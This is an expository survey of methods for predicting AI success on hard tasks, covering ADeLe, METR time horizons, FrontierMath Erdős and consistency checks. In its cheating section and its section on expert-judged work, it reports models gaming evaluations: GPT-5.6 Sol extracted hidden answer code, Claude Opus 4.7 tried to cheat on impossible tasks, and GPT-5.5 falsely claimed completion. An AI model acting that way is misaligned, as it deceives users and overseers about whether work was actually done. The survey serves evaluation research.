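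The predictions are clearly better than guessing, even on new benchmarks. They are also fairly well calibrated. The predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by an average of about 2 percentage points on familiar tasks and 5 on new benchmarks. According to the preprint, predictions based on the demand ratings were also better than those based directly on the text of the items, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

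But the strongest of the 15 models, o1, was one of the hardest to predict on new benchmarks. All 15 date from early 2025 or earlier. Current models make fewer errors on these benchmarks, so it is uncertain how well the method would predict those errors.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The number may come from the AUROC of 0.881 that Zhou and colleagues obtained for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were correct. Even a true accuracy of 88% would be less impressive for a strong model than it sounds. o1 answered 84.3% of the items correctly, so someone who always predicted success for it would be right just as often.

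The researchers split the items at random, by task, or by benchmark. None of these three splits held out the hardest levels. A predictor could train on level 5 items from one benchmark before predicting level 5 items from another, so these results don't show that success at low levels predicts success at higher ones. To test that, researchers could train the predictor on items up to level 3 and evaluate it on levels 4 and 5.

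A random forest would probably do badly on that test, because its predictions are averages of past results. If its training data included nothing harder than level 3, where a model succeeded on 70% of the items, it would predict about 70% at level 5 as well. A logistic regression can extend a downward trend beyond its training data. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple logistic regression, and it was somewhat less accurate than the random forest. Its average AUROC was 0.801 on familiar tasks and 0.710 on new benchmarks.

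The success curves extend beyond the tested items only by assumption. The top rating is "5 or above", so an item that belongs at level 5 gets the same rating as one that belongs at level 8. To complete the curves, the researchers assume that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed result half of the weight in the fit.

The assumption matters most for strong models. If a model still succeeds on 90% of level 5 items, a curve with a slope of 1 puts its ability at 7.2, and one with a slope of 0.5 puts it at 9.4. The two curves differ by only 2 or 3 percentage points at level 3, and both are close to zero at level 20. High scores at every tested level, like a run with no failures on a difficulty ladder, are weak evidence of where a model begins to fail.

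Another limitation is that much of the predictive power comes from properties other than ability. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability averaged an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that existing benchmarks partly measure things their designers didn't intend, such as whether a model has seen similar questions. However, removing these three ratings lowered the AUROC only slightly, to 0.827 and 0.731, so the other ratings contain much of the same information.

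The ratings are useful even without predictions. They can show that a supposed test of reasoning depends mostly on specialist knowledge, or that it has no hard items. *Scales++* (2025) reuses the rubrics, again with GPT-4o as the rater, to choose smaller subsets of benchmarks that cost less to run.

### Predicting difficulty without running agents

ADeLe needs a model's results on thousands of items before it can predict that model's success. For AI agents, this can be expensive, since a single complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, may take hours. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict how hard a task is for agents in general from its description alone.

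They needed a measure of actual difficulty to compare their predictions with. They collected 415,470 outcomes from 17 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and web browsing, and fitted an item response theory model to them with discrimination fixed at 1. Their main analysis covers 5,230 tasks and 497 agents.

To make a prediction, they give the task description to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which writes out some reasoning about the task without attempting it. A small open model then reads this reasoning and calculates how uncertain each next token is. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

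H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, H is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, H is only 0.06. The researchers combine the entropy values from five small models with other features, such as the structure of the description, and a regression converts these into a predicted difficulty.

The predictions are scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the actual order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. In the table, a benchmark is familiar if the predictor has seen other tasks from it.

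| Information used | Familiar benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that the predicted ranks account for about 16% of the variation in the actual ranks on familiar benchmarks and 5% on unseen ones. In another comparison, a simple linear regression identified the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

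Results on unseen benchmarks also varied a lot. The linear regression's average correlation was 0.295, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between benchmarks, so its predicted order was probably close to useless for some of them. Krsteski and Meyer describe transfer to new benchmarks as an open problem and recommend the method mainly for ranking new tasks in a suite that agents have already attempted.

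Even the weaker result may overstate how well the method would transfer to a new kind of work, because the researchers left out only one benchmark at a time. When they left out SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the predictor could still learn from SWE-bench Pro, which also consists of software repairs. To measure transfer to a new kind of work, they would have to leave out all the benchmarks of that kind together, such as every coding benchmark or every office benchmark.

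The predictions are also relative to the other tasks in the same benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark before training, so a predicted difficulty of 1 means harder than average for that benchmark. A tester can't use the predictions to decide whether a hard web-browsing task is harder than an easy mathematics problem, or to put several benchmarks on one difficulty scale.

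When a test covers many agents, a predictor can get a high AUROC simply because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. That was their reason for rescaling, and it is a good reason to be cautious about AUROC. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, even though that predictor can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

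Zhou and colleagues report a separate AUROC for each model, so differences in ability between models can't inflate their figures, but differences between benchmarks still could. ADeLe's items range from school examinations to olympiad mathematics, and a predictor that only recognized which benchmark an item came from would rank many pairs of items correctly. Reporting the AUROC for each benchmark would show how well ADeLe separates easy items from hard ones within a benchmark.

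Both methods depend on marks that may be wrong. If a faulty test rejects every correct solution, item response theory gives the task a high difficulty, even if a competent programmer could do it in minutes. Krsteski and Meyer acknowledge this and suggest finding faults by looking for tasks that turn out much harder or easier than predicted.

They illustrate the idea with two tasks from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. One task's description left out necessary information. Agents succeeded on only 9% of attempts, and the task was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The other, which the audit gave as an example of contamination, was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Two tasks chosen after the audit can't show how often the method would find a fault or raise a false alarm. An auditor could measure this by checking a random sample of tasks as well as those with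 the largest gaps between predicted and measured difficulty.

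## Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones

Krsteski and Meyer could only roughly predict a task's difficulty from its description. The time a person needs to complete a task is another measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model's results, and it applies to anything from a three-second question to a week-long project. If a model's success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer, its results on short tasks, which take little effort to check, may predict its results on long ones.

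### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The paper used 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about 3 seconds. Another, working out from examples how to convert data between two formats and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. A third, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

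The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of each task. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no measured times. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a pass or a fail.

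Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls with length. This is a logistic curve, as in item response theory, except that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a human, rather than an estimate from the models' results. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the curve is flatter, and the model reaches 80% only on tasks of less than 4 minutes. METR reports this 80% horizon as well as the 50% one.

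The 50% horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Over that period the best models' horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 11 hours and 59 minutes.

METR published its latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

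### A half-life for AI agents

A simpler curve needs only one number per model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

P = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the formula for chained steps, with each minute of human work counted as one step.

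If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, every model's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8/ln 0.5 is 0.32. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, was 25%, which is close enough given the noise. Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic one, and asked for a formal comparison.

Assuming a constant failure rate worked less well for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes. That assumption would imply an 80% horizon of 0.32 × 289, or about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

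The gap widens at higher success rates. Constant failure puts the 99% horizon at 289 × ln 0.99/ln 0.5, or about 4 minutes. A logistic curve through the two reported points has a β of 0.585, and its 99% horizon is

289 × (1/0.99 − 1)^(1/0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes

or about 7 seconds. A user who needs 99% reliability could therefore give Opus 4.5 short programming jobs on one curve and almost nothing on the other.

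Ord abandoned constant failure in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. It can be written as

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A k of 1 means that the failure rate per minute is constant, and a k below 1 means that it falls as tasks get longer. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. The table applies all three curves to Opus 4.5.

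| Curve | Reported points it passes through | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure | 50% only | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.3% |
| Logistic | 50% and 80% | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 22% |
| Weibull | 50% and 80% | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 15% |

The last column matters most for extrapolating to long tasks. The constant-failure curve gives the highest success rates for short tasks and by far the lowest for long ones.

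The data don't show whether the logistic curve or the Weibull is right. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better, but in his fits the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

More tests could settle the question, but METR's suite is far too small. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The rule of three also gives 300 for a bound of 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

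Even the 27-minute figure comes from a fitted curve. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the results on easy and hard tasks separately, and doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. METR also found in March 2026 that a mistake in its fitting procedure had made all the curves too flat, which generally made 80% horizons too short.

The slope is so uncertain that estimating it separately for each model may make predictions worse. METR (2026) compared several curves by predicting each model's results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If Opus 4.5's 50% horizon stayed at 289 minutes, its 80% horizon would be about 55 minutes and its 99% horizon a little over one minute.

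### Whether errors build up

METR's results can't directly show that agents become more reliable as they work, although a failure rate that falls with task length seems to suggest it. METR compared short tasks with different, longer ones and recorded only whether each attempt passed.

The failure rate could also fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord pointed out in his original paper. Suppose a model has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of task, with a half-life of 30 hours on familiar tasks and 1 hour on unfamiliar ones, and the suite contains equal numbers of each. The model succeeds on 49% of four-hour tasks overall. A single constant rate would predict 24% at eight hours (0.49²), but the model succeeds on 42% because it still completes most of the familiar tasks.

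A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which third a job belongs to can predict the result much better than from the horizon alone.

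A controlled experiment can avoid the problem by making every step equally hard. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it tested only whether models could keep carrying out simple instructions. The researchers scored each update separately, so an early mistake didn't make every later step count as wrong.

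Accuracy per step fell as the run got longer, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before each answer largely removed it.

Even a small decline in accuracy per step matters over many steps. If a model's accuracy drops from 99% per step to 97% after the first 50 steps, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls from 37% to 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles than a constant error rate would predict, which fits this pattern, although that model did reason before answering.

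These findings are compatible with METR's. A model keeping a running total gets no sign that it has made a mistake, whereas an agent that writes a program can run it, see it fail and fix it. Long tasks can also fail for reasons other than accumulated errors. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by o1, a model from 2024, and classed half as giving up too early. A tester who wants to predict success on a long job therefore needs to know how often the model makes mistakes and whether the job lets it detect them.

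### Where the task suite runs out

To locate a 50% horizon, a tester needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks hard enough for models to fail. In January, it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, and the times for the rest are estimates. No task takes more than 30 hours, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR warns on its tracker that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

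*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 95% interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours ran from 5 to 66 hours. With so few long tasks to constrain the curve, short-task results can distort the fit. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes and refitted the curve, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better.

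This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. If a model occasionally fails a one-minute task, the best fit is a flatter curve, which also predicts more success on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The same calculation almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Contamination could produce this result, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere, so the scores may be genuine.

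The task lengths are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are therefore likely to be overestimated. If two tasks both take eight hours, but researchers estimate 4 hours for one and 16 for the other, success on the second looks like evidence of a 16-hour ability. Correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by perhaps 25% to 40%, although METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

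Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth of horizons than in any single value, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. That is reasonable for the long-run trend, in which horizons have grown by a factor of thousands. Recent growth is less certain. Moving to the larger suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

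### Cheating

A model could also reach a longer horizon by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

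The treatment of these attempts largely determines the horizon.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range of the suite |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits a user who wants to know how often the model will do the work as requested. This could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon. Counting those attempts as successes measures how well the model can defeat the scoring program.

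METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The cheating rate may also depend on how testers word the instructions, so another laboratory could get a different horizon from the same model and tasks.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

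Human time predicts success well across METR's original suite. Kwa and colleagues report that its logarithm accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. This is partly because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, so nearly any measure that separates a three-second question from an eight-hour project would do well. Human time is a much weaker predictor among tasks of similar length, where GPT-5 is certain to succeed at some and certain to fail at others.

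The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR had outside contractors and its own programmers, who knew the code, fix a small set of problems in its software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the success of AI agents fitted the contractors' times better. If the same ratio applied, Opus 4.6's 12 hours of contractor work would take somebody who already knew the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR therefore compares its tasks to the work of a new employee or a freelancer.

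The task lengths also depend on how METR treats failed human attempts. Excluding the very short tasks, the original study used 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded. If two people finish a task in 2 hours and two give up after 6, METR records a length of 2 hours. Counting the failed attempts as evidence that a task is longer would raise the estimates, but people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are contrived, and he concludes that one can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. His objections are stronger against treating a horizon as the number of working hours a company could save than against using it to compare models on the same tasks.

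A horizon measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Within software, OpenAI found no relation between a freelance job's price and a model's chance of completing it, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

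A job can also be long because it consists of many short tasks. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could do them at the same time. Its long tasks are meant to be single pieces of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault. How a horizon applies to a 40-hour job therefore depends on which kind of job it is. If it consists of 40 independent one-hour tasks, the relevant figure is the success rate at one hour.

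Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their results on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring. A program may pass every test and still be too poorly written for its owner to use.

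The November 2026 update included open-ended tasks to examine this gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model with a time horizon of one working week can do a week of research that involves deciding what is worth doing.

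## Tasks with no known answer

METR could use programs to score an eight-hour programming task because its staff knew what a correct result should do. It had no such program for the AI evaluations it asked models to design, so its staff had to judge the designs themselves.

Some problems have no known answer, but a solution is easy to check once somebody finds one. For example, nobody knows whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but a formal proof would settle it. With other tasks, even experts can't reliably judge the result. If a shop owner asks a model whether to open a second branch and follows the advice, the shop's later sales won't show what would have happened otherwise.

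### Open problems with checkable solutions

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized all of them. One concerns sets of positive integers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same sum. It states that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. A model solves a problem by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean, so a proof checker can verify the result without an answer key.

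In the September 2026 run, each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search a large collection of mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra does far better on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's earlier benchmark, where the testers hold the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, two of the 43 problems in the corrected version are public, and scores normally cover the other 41. The score therefore appears to be 40 out of 41, or 97.6%. With one failure in 41, the failure rate on similar problems could still be as high as about 11%.

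A Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), adds that Astra has since solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. This means that AI systems have solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, but it doesn't show that any one model can solve them all reliably.

### How selection affects the comparison

The two tests differ mainly in how their problems were selected. The lack of an answer key can't alone explain the drop from 97.6% to 3%, because a model doesn't have the answers in either test, unless it has seen some of the FrontierMath solutions that OpenAI holds.

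Suppose a collection contains 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones. A model can solve 90% of the easy problems and 5% of the hard ones, or 47.5% overall. Before anyone tests the model, people solve 96% of the easy problems and 4% of the hard ones. That leaves 20 easy problems and 480 hard ones. The model can solve 42 of these 500, or 8.4%. Its ability is the same, but people have already solved most of the problems it could solve.

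*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures from Erdős's problems. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, chose them from 652 open problems for their apparent difficulty and interest. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Many people had been trying AI systems on the catalogue since 2025, and the benchmark leaves out the problems those systems had solved. It may therefore contain unusually few problems that suit AI.

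Comparing success rates can be misleading without considering how the problems were selected. In an earlier experiment, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean library. It settled nine, or 2.5%. Astra's rate was close to this, at 3%, but its result is much more impressive because the 353 statements included obscure problems and easier variants.

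Problems with short known solutions are also easier than open ones. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven by itself, and ProofCouncil, now running on Astra, solved nine. Some open conjectures may have no short proof, and a few may be impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms of mathematics.

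| Test | What the testers knew beforehand | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The final answer | 40 of 41 |
| First Proof, third batch | A proof of at most 12 pages | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Neither an answer nor a proof | 2 of 68 |

FrontierMath Erdős also differs from the other two tests in requiring a complete Lean proof, which can be a large project in itself. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in an 18-page written proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep known result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

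Astra could therefore have found correct arguments in some of its 66 failures but been unable to formalize them within the budget. A tester could estimate how much this matters by giving Astra recent written proofs of comparable problems and asking it to formalize each one on a $300 budget.

### What the 3% measures

Astra also disproved Erdős's conjecture about sums during the fixed-budget run, but the result didn't count toward the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which are about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and found that this disproof had cost $405. Counting it would have raised the score to 3 of 68, or 4.4%.

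Further attempts used larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (distinct sums) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, so its score of 2 was not luck. But a model that solves a conjecture one time in three can easily fail on a single attempt. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, about three each, and solved none. If it had a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about half the time, so it may still be able to solve some of the 56.

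The fixed-budget run is weaker evidence about the other four models. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of conjectures 74 and 126 would miss both in a quarter of runs. Probably not all four had chances that high, but any one of them might have.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. The 3% is the success rate of one model with one attempt at a set price, so it is not the limit of what AI could do in 2026. The 17 solutions don't give a comparable rate, because they came from different people and systems with unknown budgets and numbers of attempts.

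Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned in a 2026 lecture that AI companies announce their successes and not their failures. If a company announces ten solved problems, it matters whether it tried 12 or 1,000. Fixing the list of problems in advance avoids this difficulty and makes failures informative too.

### Work that experts have to judge

Much research has no equivalent of a proof checker. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are difficult because human judgement is systematically wrong, so adding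 more experts may only repeat the mistake. For instance, most physicists in the 19th century wrongly believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether.

Expert judgement can still reveal failures that automatic tests miss. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

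Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Two rejections are compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation that bounds the failure rate after a clean run. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach. But the study shows that an agent can complete the engineering, which is the easiest part to check, without producing research that specialists accept.

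Testers can learn something about how models handle tasks with no known answer by giving them tasks known to be impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such tests by AI companies on coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are known-answer tests, because the only correct response is that the task can't be done. A user has no such basis for rejecting a model's claim of success on a task that nobody knows how to judge.

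### Consistency checks

A tester who can't tell whether an answer is correct may still be able to show that several answers contradict one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried this on chess, forecasting and law in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

| Task | Relation that correct answers must satisfy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating chess positions | Equivalent positions have the same value | An engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards |
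| Forecasting sports records | A record can only stay the same or improve | GPT-4's forecasts got better and then worse |
| Deciding on bail | A worse criminal record should not help the defendant | A model granted bail only after the researchers added a felony |

In chess, for example, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning in a position without pawns or castling rights, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction. If an engine rates White as winning before the rotation and losing after it, at least one evaluation is wrong, though the tester doesn't know which, as with a disagreement between two compilers. The chess result is especially useful because the engine played better than the people testing it. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the same relations can test newer models.

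Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) developed the forecasting checks further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measuring the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing. A trader could sell the model two contracts for $0.60 each, one paying $1 if the bill passes and the other $1 if it fails. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whether or not the bill passes, for a profit of $0.20.

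The researchers also compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. This makes consistency a useful early indicator for questions that won't have an answer for years. It doesn't show that any particular forecast is right, however. A model that gives every event a 50% chance passes the check on the bill without knowing anything about it.

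A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. Suppose a tester asks a model to multiply several numbers by 24, but the model multiplies by 25 instead. It gives 425 for 17 × 24, 450 for 18 × 24 and 875 for 35 × 24. Since 17 + 18 = 35, the first two answers should add up to the third, and they do. But the correct answers are 408, 432 and 840.

One easy problem with a known answer is enough to expose the mistake, because the model would give 25 for 1 × 24. If the model's answers always satisfied the addition rule, getting that problem right would guarantee that the harder answers were right too, as with the linear parts of a cipher.

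A small, informal study from 2026 also starts with an easy question whose answer the tester can check, then measures how consistently the model answers harder questions. Unlike the addition rule, consistency doesn't connect the harder answers to the easy one. A model could answer the easy question correctly and still give the same wrong answer to a harder one every time, and a study this small can't establish how often that happens. The method can identify questions that a model answers inconsistently, but it can't confirm that consistent answers are correct.

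Relations as strong as the addition rule are rare outside mathematics. In the shop example, a tester could ask for advice on the second branch, then ask again with a higher expected rent. Advice that changes from "no" to "yes" would be inconsistent. But a model that overestimates the demand for the shop's products could pass this check at every rent and still give bad advice.

### Training on easy problems

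Known answers to easy problems can be used to train a model, as well as to predict its results on hard problems. Developers who train a model on easy problems hope it will also improve on hard ones, an improvement researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. This would be valuable for tasks where people can supply correct answers only to the easier questions.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. One plausible explanation is that the models already had most of the necessary knowledge, and the easy examples taught them how to apply it.

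Sun and colleagues, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, had more success with reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. A reward model trained on easy mathematics problems could help select good answers to harder ones. This makes sense if recognizing a good solution is easier than finding one.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee and colleagues extended the result for arithmetic. They trained models to add numbers of up to 10 digits, had them solve slightly longer problems, and trained them on their own solutions. They repeated the last two steps until the models could add 100-digit numbers. Addition uses the same method at every length, though, and researchers can check every answer. The result is therefore better evidence that models can extend a known method to longer problems than that they can move to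 a different kind of task.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each benchmark. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

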